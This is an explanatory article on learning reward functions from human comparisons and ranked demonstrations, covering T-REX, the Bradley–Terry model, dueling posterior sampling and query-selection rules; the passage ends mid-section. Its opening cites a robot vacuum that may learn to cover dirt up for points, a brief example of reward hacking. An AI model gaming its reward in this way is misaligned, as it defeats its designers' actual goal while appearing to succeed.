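# Asking for Comparisons or Learning from Ranked Demonstrations: Two Ways to Learn a Reward, and What Each Assumes of the Human Teacher

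## How does a learner infer a reward from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a numerical score that its designers supply. The result depends heavily on that score, but for many tasks people cannot write a good one. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points when its camera sees no dirt, and so may learn to cover the dirt up. A program can instead learn the score from people's judgements of which behaviour is better. A person can compare pairs of behaviours during training, or rank a fixed set of demonstrations before it starts. These approaches require different things of the person, but they usually use the same equation to turn judgements into numbers.

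Suppose a robot is in a room of square tiles with a charging dock at one end. Each attempt, or episode, lasts ten time steps, and in each step the robot moves one tile or waits. The reward for each step is 1 if the robot spends it on the dock and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in one episode, which here are the tiles and the moves. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory or segment. The shortest route to the dock takes four steps and leaves six on the dock, so the highest possible return is 6. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

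Suppose nobody has written down the reward. A teacher (the person whose judgements the learning algorithm, or learner, uses) steers the robot by remote control three times. The teacher knows what good docking looks like but handles the controls badly, and the robot goes the long way round a table, docking after six, seven and nine steps. The true returns are 4, 3 and 1. The learner sees the trajectories but not these returns.

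### Why demonstrations alone tend to cap the learner

The simplest use of the three recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, so a cloned robot also goes round the table. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that explains the demonstrations, then trains a new policy on that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm with a guarantee. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learned policy scores close to the expert on that reward, even if the algorithm never recovers the reward itself. This guarantee is useful when the expert is a skilled driver, but with the clumsy teacher it only ensures that the robot docks about as well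 as the teacher does.

The cap arises because inverse reinforcement learning typically looks for a reward under which the demonstrations appear near-optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, which introduced the ranked-demonstration method T-REX. If the demonstrations are mediocre, mediocre behaviour then scores near the top. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe one mechanism, in which maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators did often. In the room, the tiles around the table would get that high reward. Wirth and colleagues add that the expert supplies every trajectory, so the learner gets no feedback on anything the expert did not do.

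This is a tendency and not a law. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features:

J\* − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here J\* is the best achievable return and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations. The term ε_Φ measures how much the trained policy's experience differs from the optimal policy's, ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The demonstrator must therefore leave enough room for improvement, and the learned reward must be accurate enough to use it. The condition is strict because, with γ at 0.99, the last term multiplies the reward error by 200, so an error of 0.01 takes up 2 points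 of the gap between J\* and J(D). A blog walkthrough of the proof, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, notes that a single large error at one state can break the inequality. A learner may still beat its demonstrator when the condition fails, but this is not guaranteed.

### The all-zero reward, and how one ranking removes it

Ng and Russell named a deeper difficulty, degeneracy, in which a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero and is therefore optimal, so the all-zero reward is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. In the ten-step room, any constant reward also makes every policy optimal, since every trajectory earns ten times the constant. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a further criterion to avoid such answers. Ng and Russell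 preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

A single strict comparison rules out the all-zero reward. If the teacher ranks the six-step docking above the nine-step docking, an acceptable reward must give the first a higher return than the second, but the all-zero reward gives both 0. When the reward is a weighted sum, each comparison cuts the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out the weights on one side. Brown, Goo and Niekum showed that seven random cuts are enough to remove 99% of the ambiguity, though they also say that nobody can sample such cuts on the true reward in practice.

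A ranking can rule out the worst rewards without identifying the right one. Kim and colleagues observe that the theory behind ranked demonstrations guarantees improvement over the demonstrator, but not recovery of the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. They also construct datasets on which a ranking-based estimator keeps a fixed error, while the error bound for their own method, which uses a declared limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator is, shrinks towards zero. A ranking also requires strict preferences, so the learner learns nothing from comparing two equally good demonstrators who specialise in different tasks.

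A degenerate reward can also go unnoticed in experiments. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced all the rewards with zeros or a constant in standard benchmarks where a policy learns only from recorded data. In many of these benchmarks, the resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the true rewards, or better. Their performance came mostly from the quality of the recorded data, so a high score on those tasks is poor evidence that a method learned a good reward.

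### From a preference to a number

An inequality between two returns leaves no room for a teacher who makes mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces it with a probability. Write R(A) for the return that the learned reward gives to trajectory A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The predicted chance that the teacher prefers the option with the higher return depends only on the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, an advantage of 2 gives 88% and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo scale in chess, on which a difference in points predicts the chance of winning. These percentages assume a temperature of 1. The temperature is a constant that divides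 the difference in returns and represents how noisy the teacher is. At a temperature of 2, an advantage of 2 gives only 73%. Whether real people answer this way is an empirical question.

To fit the reward, the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a strict preference is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual choice:

loss = − Σ log P(preferred trajectory over the other)

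The teacher's ranking of the three dockings contains three pairs. Under the all-zero reward, each pair has probability one half and adds log 2, about 0.69, to the loss, for a total of 2.08. Under the true reward, the advantages are 1, 2 and 3, and the total falls to 0.49. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, prove that for losses of this family, once the total is below log 2, the learned reward orders every compared pair as the teacher did. This holds here because any pair that the reward ties or reverses contributes at least log 2 by itself.

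Suppose the learner stores one reward per tile. For each pair, it changes a tile's reward in proportion to (1 − P) times the number of extra steps that the preferred trajectory spent on that tile. The six-step run spent four steps on the dock and the nine-step run spent one, so the dock's reward rises. Rewards fall on tiles where the slower run spent more steps, and don't change on tiles that both runs used equally. If the model already predicts a pair well, P is near 1 and the rewards barely change. After enough training, the dock has a high reward, the detour has a low one, and the tiles on the direct route, which no demonstration crossed, remain at zero. A policy trained on these rewards goes straight to the dock and earns a true return of 6, compared with 4 for the best demonstration. A neural network would instead estimate rewards for the uncrossed tiles by generalising from the others,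 which may help or hurt.

Comparisons still do not fully determine the reward. Adding a constant to every reward changes both returns equally when the trajectories have the same length, so the data cannot determine the zero point. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Perfectly consistent labels do not determine the scale either. In the docking task, doubling the true reward further lowers the loss, from 0.49 to 0.15, without changing which policy is best.

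### One loss, different sources of labels

Nothing in the formula depends on where the trajectories came from. Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips, one to two seconds long, of the learner's own behaviour. Their loss has two terms per pair, each weighted by the share of the teacher's preference that falls on that clip. A tie puts half on each; a strict preference puts everything on one, and the other term vanishes. What remains is, symbol for symbol, the loss that T-REX minimises over demonstrations ranked in advance, apart from small matters such as whether the reward depends on actions as well as states. A ranking of 12 demonstrations with no ties simply supplies 66 such pairs at once. (In practice Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the human answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.)

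The approaches differ in who generates the behaviours, who chooses the pairs, and whether the labels arrive before or during policy training. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time: the policy produced trajectories, people compared clips from them, and the reward model updated on the answers and supplied new rewards to the policy. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) also collects labels during policy training, with one comparison between two new trajectories in every round. T-REX finishes learning its reward before policy training begins. Given the ranking, reward learning becomes ordinary classification and needs no access to the environment, and nobody has to supervise the policy training that follows.

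Several methods fall between asking for comparisons and learning from ranked demonstrations. Shin and colleagues let the learner choose its questions, but only from a fixed pool of recorded trajectories, so a physical robot doesn't have to perform risky behaviour for someone to judge. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use a fixed pool and report good results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations and continues with live comparisons. LEOPARD, by Brown, Ek and Mullins, combines preferences and ranked demonstrations, including failed ones, in a single loss. D-REX, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, needs no human rankings. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing noise to the clone, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour.

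| Method | Who generates the behaviours | Who chooses the pairs | When the labels arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live comparison of clips, Christiano and colleagues | The learner's current policy | The learner, where its reward models disagree most | Throughout policy training |
| Dueling posterior sampling, Novoseller and colleagues | The learner, with two policies per round | The learner: the two trajectories it has just run | After every round |
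| Active labelling of a fixed pool, Shin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues | Whoever recorded the dataset | The learner, from the pool | In rounds, before the final policy training |
| Preferences plus ranked demonstrations (LEOPARD), Brown and colleagues | Teacher and learner | The rankings imply some pairs; the learner's behaviour supplies the rest | Before and during policy training |
| Ranked demonstrations (T-REX), Brown and colleagues | The demonstrator | The ranking implies every pair; a program samples from them | Before policy training |
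| Automatic ranking (D-REX), Brown and colleagues | Noisy copies of the demonstrator | A program, by noise level | Before policy training, with no human labels |

Both lines of work are older than their deep-learning versions. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and an algorithm estimated returns from the rankings and proposed new policies. *APRIL* (2012), by the same three researchers, added active querying. It was motivated by swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour but can often still say which attempt is better. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012) provided a formal framework. For fixed data, *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro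 and Minami, 2012) derived pairwise preferences from people's ratings of recorded dialogues. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning discards this information because it treats all its examples as equally good. Most of these early systems scored behaviour with a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks instead and trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions. T-REX brought deep networks to ranked demonstrations in 2019, and D-REX and dueling posterior sampling appeared the same year. The interactive method has changed little since. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which takes its labels from a model that reads images and text instead of from a person, still describes the standard procedure as alternating between policy training and fitting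 a Bradley–Terry model to a growing set of comparisons.

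## How does dueling posterior sampling learn by asking?

Dueling posterior sampling (DPS) learns a task from comparisons between pairs of its own attempts. It maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over possible models of the task given the evidence so far. In each round it draws two models from it at random, acts according to each, and asks the teacher which result is better. Novoseller and colleagues built DPS by combining the older algorithm Self-Sparring, which learns from comparisons between single choices, with another, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which handles sequences of actions but needs a numerical reward at every step.

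### Self-Sparring and the dueling bandit

Self-Sparring addresses the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, or arms, from a set of K and gets a noisy answer about which is better. The arms might be medical treatments or ways to order search results. The learner tries to keep its cumulative regret low, which means choosing poor arms no more often than necessary. Each time it chooses an arm, its regret grows by the probability that the best arm beats that arm, minus one half. If the best arm beats some arm 70% of the time, choosing that arm adds 0.2. Comparing the best arm with itself adds no regret.

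*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm, which counts each arm's wins and losses. To choose an arm, it draws a plausible win rate for every arm from a Beta distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for an arm with few duels and narrow for an arm with many. The algorithm makes two such choices independently, runs the duel and updates the counts. If two arms have dueled four times and arm A has won three, each choice still picks arm B about 10% of the time, so the algorithm keeps testing B despite A's early lead.

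Sui and colleagues proved that the choices converge on the best arm, and that regret eventually grows in proportion to K ln T / Δ, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the best two arms. The proof assumes approximate linearity, which means that if one arm is clearly better than another, it also does clearly better against any weaker third arm. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) also describes a version for continuous sets of related arms, in which each duel also updates the estimates for similar arms.

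A bandit problem is reinforcement learning with a single state. With many states, the learner chooses a policy but the teacher judges a trajectory, which depends partly on chance. The teacher also judges the whole episode, without saying which steps mattered.

### One round of the algorithm

DPS requires a finite set of states and actions. In the theory, episodes also have a fixed length. Each round has five steps:

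1. The learner draws a complete model of the task from the posterior. The model contains the dynamics, meaning the chance that each action in each state leads to each next state. It also contains a reward for every state-action pair (a state together with an action taken in it).
2. The learner treats this model as true and computes its best policy by value iteration, a standard procedure that works backwards from the last step of the episode.
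3. It draws another model independently and computes the best policy for that one.
4. It runs each policy for one episode, and the teacher says which trajectory is better.
5. It updates the posterior. For the dynamics, this only requires counting how often each action led to each next state. For the rewards, the learner must work out which state-action pairs account for the teacher's answer. This problem is called credit assignment.

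The random draws make the learner explore. Suppose the docking robot has never entered one corner of the room. The comparisons so far provide no information about the reward there, so the posterior still allows a wide range of values for those tiles. Sooner or later a draw gives them a high reward, and the best policy for that draw sends the robot to the corner. If the teacher dislikes the result, high rewards for the corner become less likely in later draws. A learner that always acted on its best estimate might never go there.

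If the posterior is exact, the learner runs each policy with probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The learner therefore tries many policies while it has little evidence and settles on one as it gathers more. Some other query-selection rules search for the pair whose comparison would be most informative, but dueling posterior sampling does not.

### Four assumptions

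The theory rests on four formal assumptions. The first is that the teacher's utility for a trajectory is the sum of fixed rewards for the state-action pairs in it. If x lists how many times the trajectory visits each pair and r lists the rewards, the utility is the product r·x, the trajectory's return. This excludes some ordinary preferences. A teacher who dislikes jerky motion may object to a left turn only because it follows a right turn, and a sum over separate steps cannot express that unless the state records the previous action.

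The second assumption is that the probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(trajectory 2 preferred to trajectory 1) = ½ + g(r·x₂ − r·x₁)

The link function g must never decrease, and swapping the trajectories must flip its sign. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, but the regret theorem uses a linear link, in which each extra unit of utility adds the same amount to the probability. With the scale set so that g(z) = z, probabilities stay between 0 and 1 only if no two trajectories differ in utility by more than ½.

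Third, the noise in the answers must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that it averages to zero given everything that happened in earlier rounds, and that large errors are no more common than under some bell curve. The condition on large errors holds automatically, because each answer takes one of only two values. The zero average demands more of the teacher, and it fails if, for example, the teacher tires and begins to favour whichever trajectory came last. Finally, the length of the reward vector r must be below a known limit, which the learner uses to decide how widely to spread its draws.

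### How one answer becomes two rewards

Novoseller and colleagues tested several methods of credit assignment, and proved their theorem for Bayesian linear regression. Let xᵢ be the visit counts of the second trajectory in round i minus those of the first, and let yᵢ be +½ if the teacher preferred the second and −½ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, where M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which finds the rewards that best predict the answers while a penalty, λ, pulls them towards zero. The learner then draws rewards from a Gaussian distribution centred on r̂ with covariance β²M⁻¹, where β grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

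As an example, shrink the docking task to two state-action pairs, one on the dock and one off it, with episodes of three steps. The first trajectory has visit counts (1, 2), so it spends one step on the dock and two off it. The second has counts (3, 0), and the teacher prefers it. The difference x is (2, −2) and y is ½. With λ set to 1,

M = [5, −4; −4, 5] and M⁻¹ = (1/9) × [5, 4; 4, 5]

where the semicolons separate the rows. The product yx is (1, −1), so the estimate is r̂ = (1/9, −1/9). The learner has credited the dock and blamed the floor equally. Without the penalty, the smallest rewards that reproduce the answer exactly would be (1/8, −1/8).

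Ignoring β, the comparison reduces the variance of the difference between the two rewards from 2 to 2/9, but leaves the variance of their sum at 2. As in the full docking task, adding a constant to every reward changes neither the teacher's answer nor the best policy when episodes have equal length, so the learner cannot learn the sum and does not need it. The proof sets aside all such irrelevant directions in reward space, including any that arise because the dynamics force every policy to visit some state equally often.

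The uncertainty after a round depends on which trajectories the learner compared, not on how the teacher answered. Suppose the teacher sees the same pair again and reverses the answer. The estimate returns to (0, 0), but the variance of the difference falls further, to 2/17. The learner is now more confident that the two rewards are close, which is a sensible conclusion when the teacher cannot decide between the trajectories.

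In this example, exploration also fades as comparisons accumulate. If β is 1, 68% of draws after the first comparison give the dock the higher reward, and the other 32% give the floor the higher reward. After ten comparisons of this pair with the same winner, the dock gets the higher reward in 94% of draws.

### The regret theorem

Cumulative regret in this setting is the expected return that the learner gives up, compared with running the best policy in every episode. Both policies in a round count. If the best docking policy earns 6 and the two policies earn 4 and 5 on average, the round adds 3 to the regret. The main theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the expected regret of DPS grows at an asymptotic rate of

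S√(2AT log A)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, T is the number of steps taken and δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. The expectation is Bayesian, so it also averages over the tasks that the learner's prior allows. Because the total grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and halves each time the number of steps quadruples. The regret bound for PSRL, which sees the true rewards, also grows with the square root of T apart from a logarithmic factor. In the long run, then, learning from comparisons need not make regret grow much faster.

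The rate is asymptotic, so it describes growth only after enough rounds, and the theorem gives no figure for how many are enough. The formula is also loose for small tasks. The test task RiverSwim has 6 states, 2 actions and 50-step episodes, so the rate is about 10√T. Under the linear link, no trajectory can fall short of the best by more than ½, so even the worst possible learner would lose at most 1 per round of two trajectories, or T/100 in total. The formula drops below that figure only after a million steps, which is 10,000 comparisons.

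The first of the proof's three stages shows that both policies converge to the best one. If the learner stopped visiting some state-action pair, the posterior for that pair's reward would stop narrowing, and the learner would eventually draw a reward high enough to send a policy back there. It therefore visits every reachable pair infinitely often, and its model of the dynamics converges to the truth. A similar argument shows that the uncertainty about the rewards shrinks in every relevant direction.

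The next stage holds the distribution of one policy fixed and bounds the regret of the other. It uses the information ratio, a tool that Russo and Van Roy developed for bandits:

Γ = (expected regret in this round)² / (information gained in this round about which policy is best)

If Γ has an upper limit, the learner can only have high regret in rounds that also teach it a lot. The total amount to learn is finite because episodes of h steps allow at most A^(Sh) deterministic policies, so identifying the best one takes at most Sh log A units of information. Novoseller and colleagues argue that Γ eventually falls to SA/2 or below. Over N rounds, the regret of this one policy is then at most √(SA/2 × Sh log A × N). Since the policy takes T = Nh steps, this equals S√(AT log A / 2). The last stage of the proof shows that the limit on Γ still holds when the other policy's distribution changes from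 round to round, as long as it converges. Doubling the result to cover both policies gives the theorem.

The more common proof technique for linear bandits does not work for DPS because it assumes that every action that adds to regret also contributes fully to learning. Both trajectories add to regret, but only the difference between them gives information about the rewards. If the task has no randomness, the two trajectories are identical once both policies have converged, so comparing them gives no information.

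The regret rate is less secure than the convergence result. The information-ratio argument needs the chance of drawing a policy to equal the posterior probability that it is best, which requires draws from an exact posterior. Novoseller's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, explains that the Gaussian used for the draws is not the exact posterior, because binary answers do not follow a Gaussian distribution and the factor β widens the draws further. The thesis proves convergence for both the linear and the logistic link, but for the regret rate it relies on empirical bounds on the information ratio, which support the rate without proving it. Novoseller estimated the ratio in 600 simulations with Gaussian feedback and 80 with binary preferences, all in small tasks with known dynamics. In every simulation, the ratio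 stayed well below the number of state-action pairs.

The theorem also does not cover the logistic link of the Bradley–Terry model, which most other methods in this field use, and it needs a small, discrete state space. The analysed version estimates a separate reward for every state-action pair, so a comparison involving one tile provides no information about a similar tile that neither trajectory visited. The regret rate grows linearly with the number of states, and value iteration must compute a value for each state at every step of the episode. This is manageable with a hundred states, but not when the states are images from a robot's camera.

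### Experiments with simulated teachers

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm.

| Environment | Size | Episode length | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 states, 2 actions | 50 steps | A small reward is easy to find, while the larger one takes sustained exploration |
| Random tasks | 10 states, 5 actions | 50 steps | The randomly generated dynamics and rewards are sparse |
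| Mountain Car | 100 states, 3 actions | Up to 500 steps | A weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill |

The teacher was a program that compared the true returns of the two trajectories and added noise. Four noise settings followed the logistic model. In RiverSwim and the random tasks, these ranged from almost perfect answers to a temperature of 10, at which a trajectory whose return is 10 points higher wins only 73% of the time. A fifth setting used the linear model and was even noisier, with an advantage one tenth of the maximum possible winning 55% of the time. This teacher satisfies the assumption of additive utility by construction, so the experiments do not test whether people's preferences do.

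The researchers compared DPS with two other algorithms. Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) also learns from comparisons, but explores by taking a uniformly random action with some probability. PSRL receives the true reward at every step, so its performance is the best that could be expected from a learner with only comparisons. DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with PSRL. The researchers tuned EPMC separately for each noise setting but tuned DPS only on the least noisy one, so the tuning did not favour DPS.

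However, EPMC is a weak baseline. Its random actions are a poor way to cross RiverSwim, where the learner must choose the same action many times in a row to reach the large reward. EPMC also assumes that the compared trajectories start in the same state, whereas the Mountain Car episodes started in random ones. Novoseller and colleagues left out many of the other methods available at the time because those methods assume a simulator they can run freely between questions, or try to minimise the number of questions. The results therefore show that DPS works in small tasks, but are weak evidence of how it ranks among preference-based methods.

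In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did best with the second-least noisy teacher. Almost perfect answers made it harder for the learner to move on from the small reward it found first. The choice of credit-assignment model mattered little overall, though versions based on Gaussian processes often did best, even though the regret theorem doesn't cover them. Gaussian processes can share information between similar states, as the tuned Gaussian-process regression did in Mountain Car between neighbouring positions and speeds.

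### Minimising lost reward instead of labels

DPS gives equal weight to limiting runs of the system and limiting questions to the teacher. It asks one question for every two episodes, even when the answer seems obvious, so low regret doesn't mean that it needs few labels. Christiano and colleagues, whose agents practised in simulators between questions, needed to save the person's time instead. DPS suits cases where the attempts themselves must be kept few, such as experiments on patients, or a robot working with a person whose reactions nobody can simulate.

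Some attempts are burdensome, such as walking in an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the legs. Novoseller describes experiments with a related algorithm, LineCoSpar, which adjusted six features of the walk, including step length and pelvis tilt. Each person tried 30 gaits and gave at most 29 comparisons between consecutive ones, along with suggestions for improvement. The person then compared the gait the algorithm had selected as best with four random gaits, without knowing that this final test had begun. Because every comparison required someone to walk in the machine, the algorithm had to avoid trying many uncomfortable gaits just to learn how bad they were.

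The focus on regret also affects the learned reward. Once the learner has good evidence that a region is poor, finding out exactly how poor does little to reduce regret. Novoseller illustrates this with a 150-round simulation in which CoSpar, the predecessor of LineCoSpar, concentrated on finding and exploring the best region instead of learning an accurate utility everywhere. A reward learned this way is enough to keep choosing good behaviour in the same task, but it is less suited to reuse in a new environment, where the best behaviour may pass through states that the learner had stopped visiting.

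### Guarantees for a finite number of rounds

Later work replaced the asymptotic rate with bounds that hold after any number of rounds. (A related paper, *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025), lists DPS among the finite-time results, but the original theorem is only asymptotic.) *Dueling RL* (2021) gives two such bounds. If the learner knows the dynamics, its regret after T rounds is at most of order

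d log(T/δ) √T

where d is the number of features that describe a trajectory. If it must learn the dynamics as well, the bound becomes

(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SATH)

where H is the episode length. Both bounds leave out further logarithmic factors. The reward in this setting is a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory, so it does not have to break down into separate steps. With suitable features it could represent the teacher who dislikes jerky motion.

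An algorithm with a regret bound can still take too long to run. Optimistic methods explore by acting on the most favourable model that the evidence still allows. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such algorithm with a finite-time guarantee as computationally infeasible, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the state space. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) uses random draws instead, as DPS does. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features, the episode length and the number of actions, except for the step that fits the reward, whose running time depends on the link function. The method allows a more general link than the linear one. It uses a randomised rule to decide when to ask for a label, and provably achieves a near-optimal trade-off between regret and the number of questions.

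*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the goal from low regret to finding a near-optimal policy in as few episodes as possible. It starts with a learner that receives a numerical score at the end of each episode, then replaces the score with comparisons that follow a Bradley–Terry-type model and obtains the same guarantee on the number of episodes. This suggests that, in theory, comparisons can replace scores with little loss if the model of the teacher is correct.

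*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) partly relaxes that condition. Its learner receives answers from several sources, which may depart from the true preferences as long as their total deviation stays within a fixed budget. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on regret that grow in the same way with the number of episodes, the number of sources and the budget. The learner compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy, such as a controller that people have already approved as safe, instead of comparing two new policies. The guarantees concern the predicted probabilities of the answers, not the rewards themselves, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward.

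## How is the next question chosen, and does choosing beat asking at random?

A comparison between two trajectories gives the learner at most one bit of information, and most comparisons give less. If the teacher has already preferred many early dockings to late ones, one more such question will hardly change the learned reward. A query-selection rule scores the possible questions and picks the best, so that the teacher has to answer fewer of them. Dueling posterior sampling has no such rule. Drawing pairs at random takes almost no computation, so a selection rule is only worth using if it needs fewer answers than random selection.

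### Scoring a question

Suppose the learner has narrowed the docking robot's reward down to two equally likely candidates. Both reward time on the dock, but only one penalizes crossing the rug in the middle of the room. The learner could show the teacher two runs that avoid the rug and take equally long to dock, one from the left and one from the right. The two runs have equal returns under either candidate, so under both there is a 50% chance that the teacher prefers the left one.

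The learner could instead compare a shortcut across the rug with a slower route around it. If the shortcut's return is higher by 2.2 under one reward and lower by 2.2 under the other, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the teacher will choose the shortcut with probability 90% under the first reward and 10% under the second.

The average prediction is 50% for both questions, so the learner is equally unsure of the answer to each. But the answer to the left-or-right question cannot help it choose between the rewards. If the teacher picks the short cut over the detour, the probability that the rug doesn't matter rises from 50% to 90%. Information gain measures this difference:

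information gain = h(average prediction) − average of h(prediction), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The function h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% or 10%, and 0 when the answer is certain. The left-or-right question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the rug question yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A rule that picks the most uncertain average prediction would rank the two questions equally, because the average prediction is 50% for both.

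Volume removal, an early rule, has this weakness. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* for rewards that are weighted sums of features. After an answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each reward by the probability of that answer under that reward. The total falls below 1, and the rule picks the question with the largest expected fall. For a question with two possible answers, the expected fall is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one answer, averaged over the possible rewards weighted by their current probabilities. The expected fall is therefore largest when p is one half. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library of query-selection rules, accordingly describe volume removal as a search for questions on which each answer is equally likely.

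If the teacher never made mistakes, this would be a good rule. Every reward would predict 0% or 100%, so an average of 50% would mean that the answer rules out half of the probability. With a noisy teacher, an average of 50% can also mean that every reward predicts 50%. This happens when a question shows the same trajectory twice, so that question gets the highest possible score. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that volume removal can produce such a question, and they prove that it scores zero, the lowest possible, under their version of information gain.

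Under a third rule, ensemble disagreement, the learner trains several reward models on the same answers and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most. This rule also separates the two questions about the docking robot, but it does not always agree with information gain. The table shows scores for four questions, again with two equally likely rewards.

| Predictions of the two rewards | Expected volume removed | Variance of the predictions | Information gain |
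|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 70% and 30% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
| 99% and 59% | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.21 bits |

The last two questions have the same variance, but the one with predictions of 99% and 59% provides almost twice as much information. If the teacher gives the answer that had only a 1% chance under one reward, that reward is almost certainly wrong. Volume removal ranks the less informative question higher.

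Information gain also tends to favour questions that people can answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues made this argument in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which introduced the rule for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The second term in the formula subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the true reward. A question therefore scores high only if the teacher would be fairly sure of the answer, whichever reward is the right one. Volume removal, by contrast, often presents two very similar trajectories, so the teacher has to guess. Bıyık and colleagues also found that learning became more efficient when people could answer "About Equal". However, the formula measures ease only under the assumed model of the teacher, and two long videos may be hard to compare even when their returns are far apart.

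### Sequences, batches and goals

Ideally, the learner would plan a whole sequence of questions, because the best second question depends on the answer to the first. That problem is NP-hard, so in practice the computation becomes unmanageable as the sequence grows. Under these rules, the learner therefore plans only one question ahead.

Choosing a question also takes time, and the teacher may have to wait. The learner can save time by preparing several questions at once, but the highest-scoring ones are usually nearly identical, so one answer makes most of the others redundant. The methods in APReL first keep a larger set of high-scoring questions and then pick a varied batch from it. One method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and removes the one with the lower score. Batches save computing time, but the learner usually needs more answers in total.

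The right rule also depends on the purpose of the questions. Information gain as defined above measures how much an answer reveals about the whole reward, so the learner may ask which of two bad trajectories is worse. That is wasteful if the designer only needs the best trajectory in one setting. Bıyık and colleagues found it impractical to directly compute how much an answer reveals about the best trajectory, so they required one of the two trajectories in each question to be the learner's current best guess. In simulations, this variant came closest to the best trajectory when there were few answers. The original rule took much longer to compute and did better, if at all, only after many questions.

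### Disagreement in the 2017 pipeline

Computing information gain requires samples from the posterior over rewards. This is manageable for a reward with a few weights, but difficult for a neural network with thousands. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system used an ensemble instead.

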